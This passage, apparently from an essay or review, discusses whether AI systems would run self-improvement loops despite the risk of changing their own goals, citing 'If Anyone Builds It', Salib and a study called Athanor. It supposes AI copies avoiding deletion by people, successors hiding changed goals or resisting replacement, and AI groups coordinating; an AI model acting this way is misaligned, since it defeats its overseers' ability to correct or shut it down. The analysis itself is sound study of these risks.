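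If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* takes the opposite view, arguing that an AI can probably achieve more of whatever it is trying to achieve by becoming smarter, so AIs that can improve themselves probably will. This identifies the benefit that an AI would weigh against the risk of changed goals, though it doesn't directly answer that worry. Copies that expect people to find and delete them are also in danger if they stay the same, so they might prefer a successor that shares most of their goals to no successor at all.

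An AI could also reduce the risk by retraining one copy, testing it, and keeping the old weights as a backup. Testing would catch changes that show up in behaviour, but a successor with different goals might hide them or resist being replaced by the old version. But the loop allows small steps, and a version that has changed only slightly is easier to compare with the one before it.

In a large population, even if most copies were reluctant to run the loop, one willing group with training hardware could start it. The others might then feel they had to follow to avoid falling behind. Salib replies, citing research in game theory, that AIs may be better than people at making and keeping agreements. *Athanor* does not test either view, because its agents changed a model other than their own.
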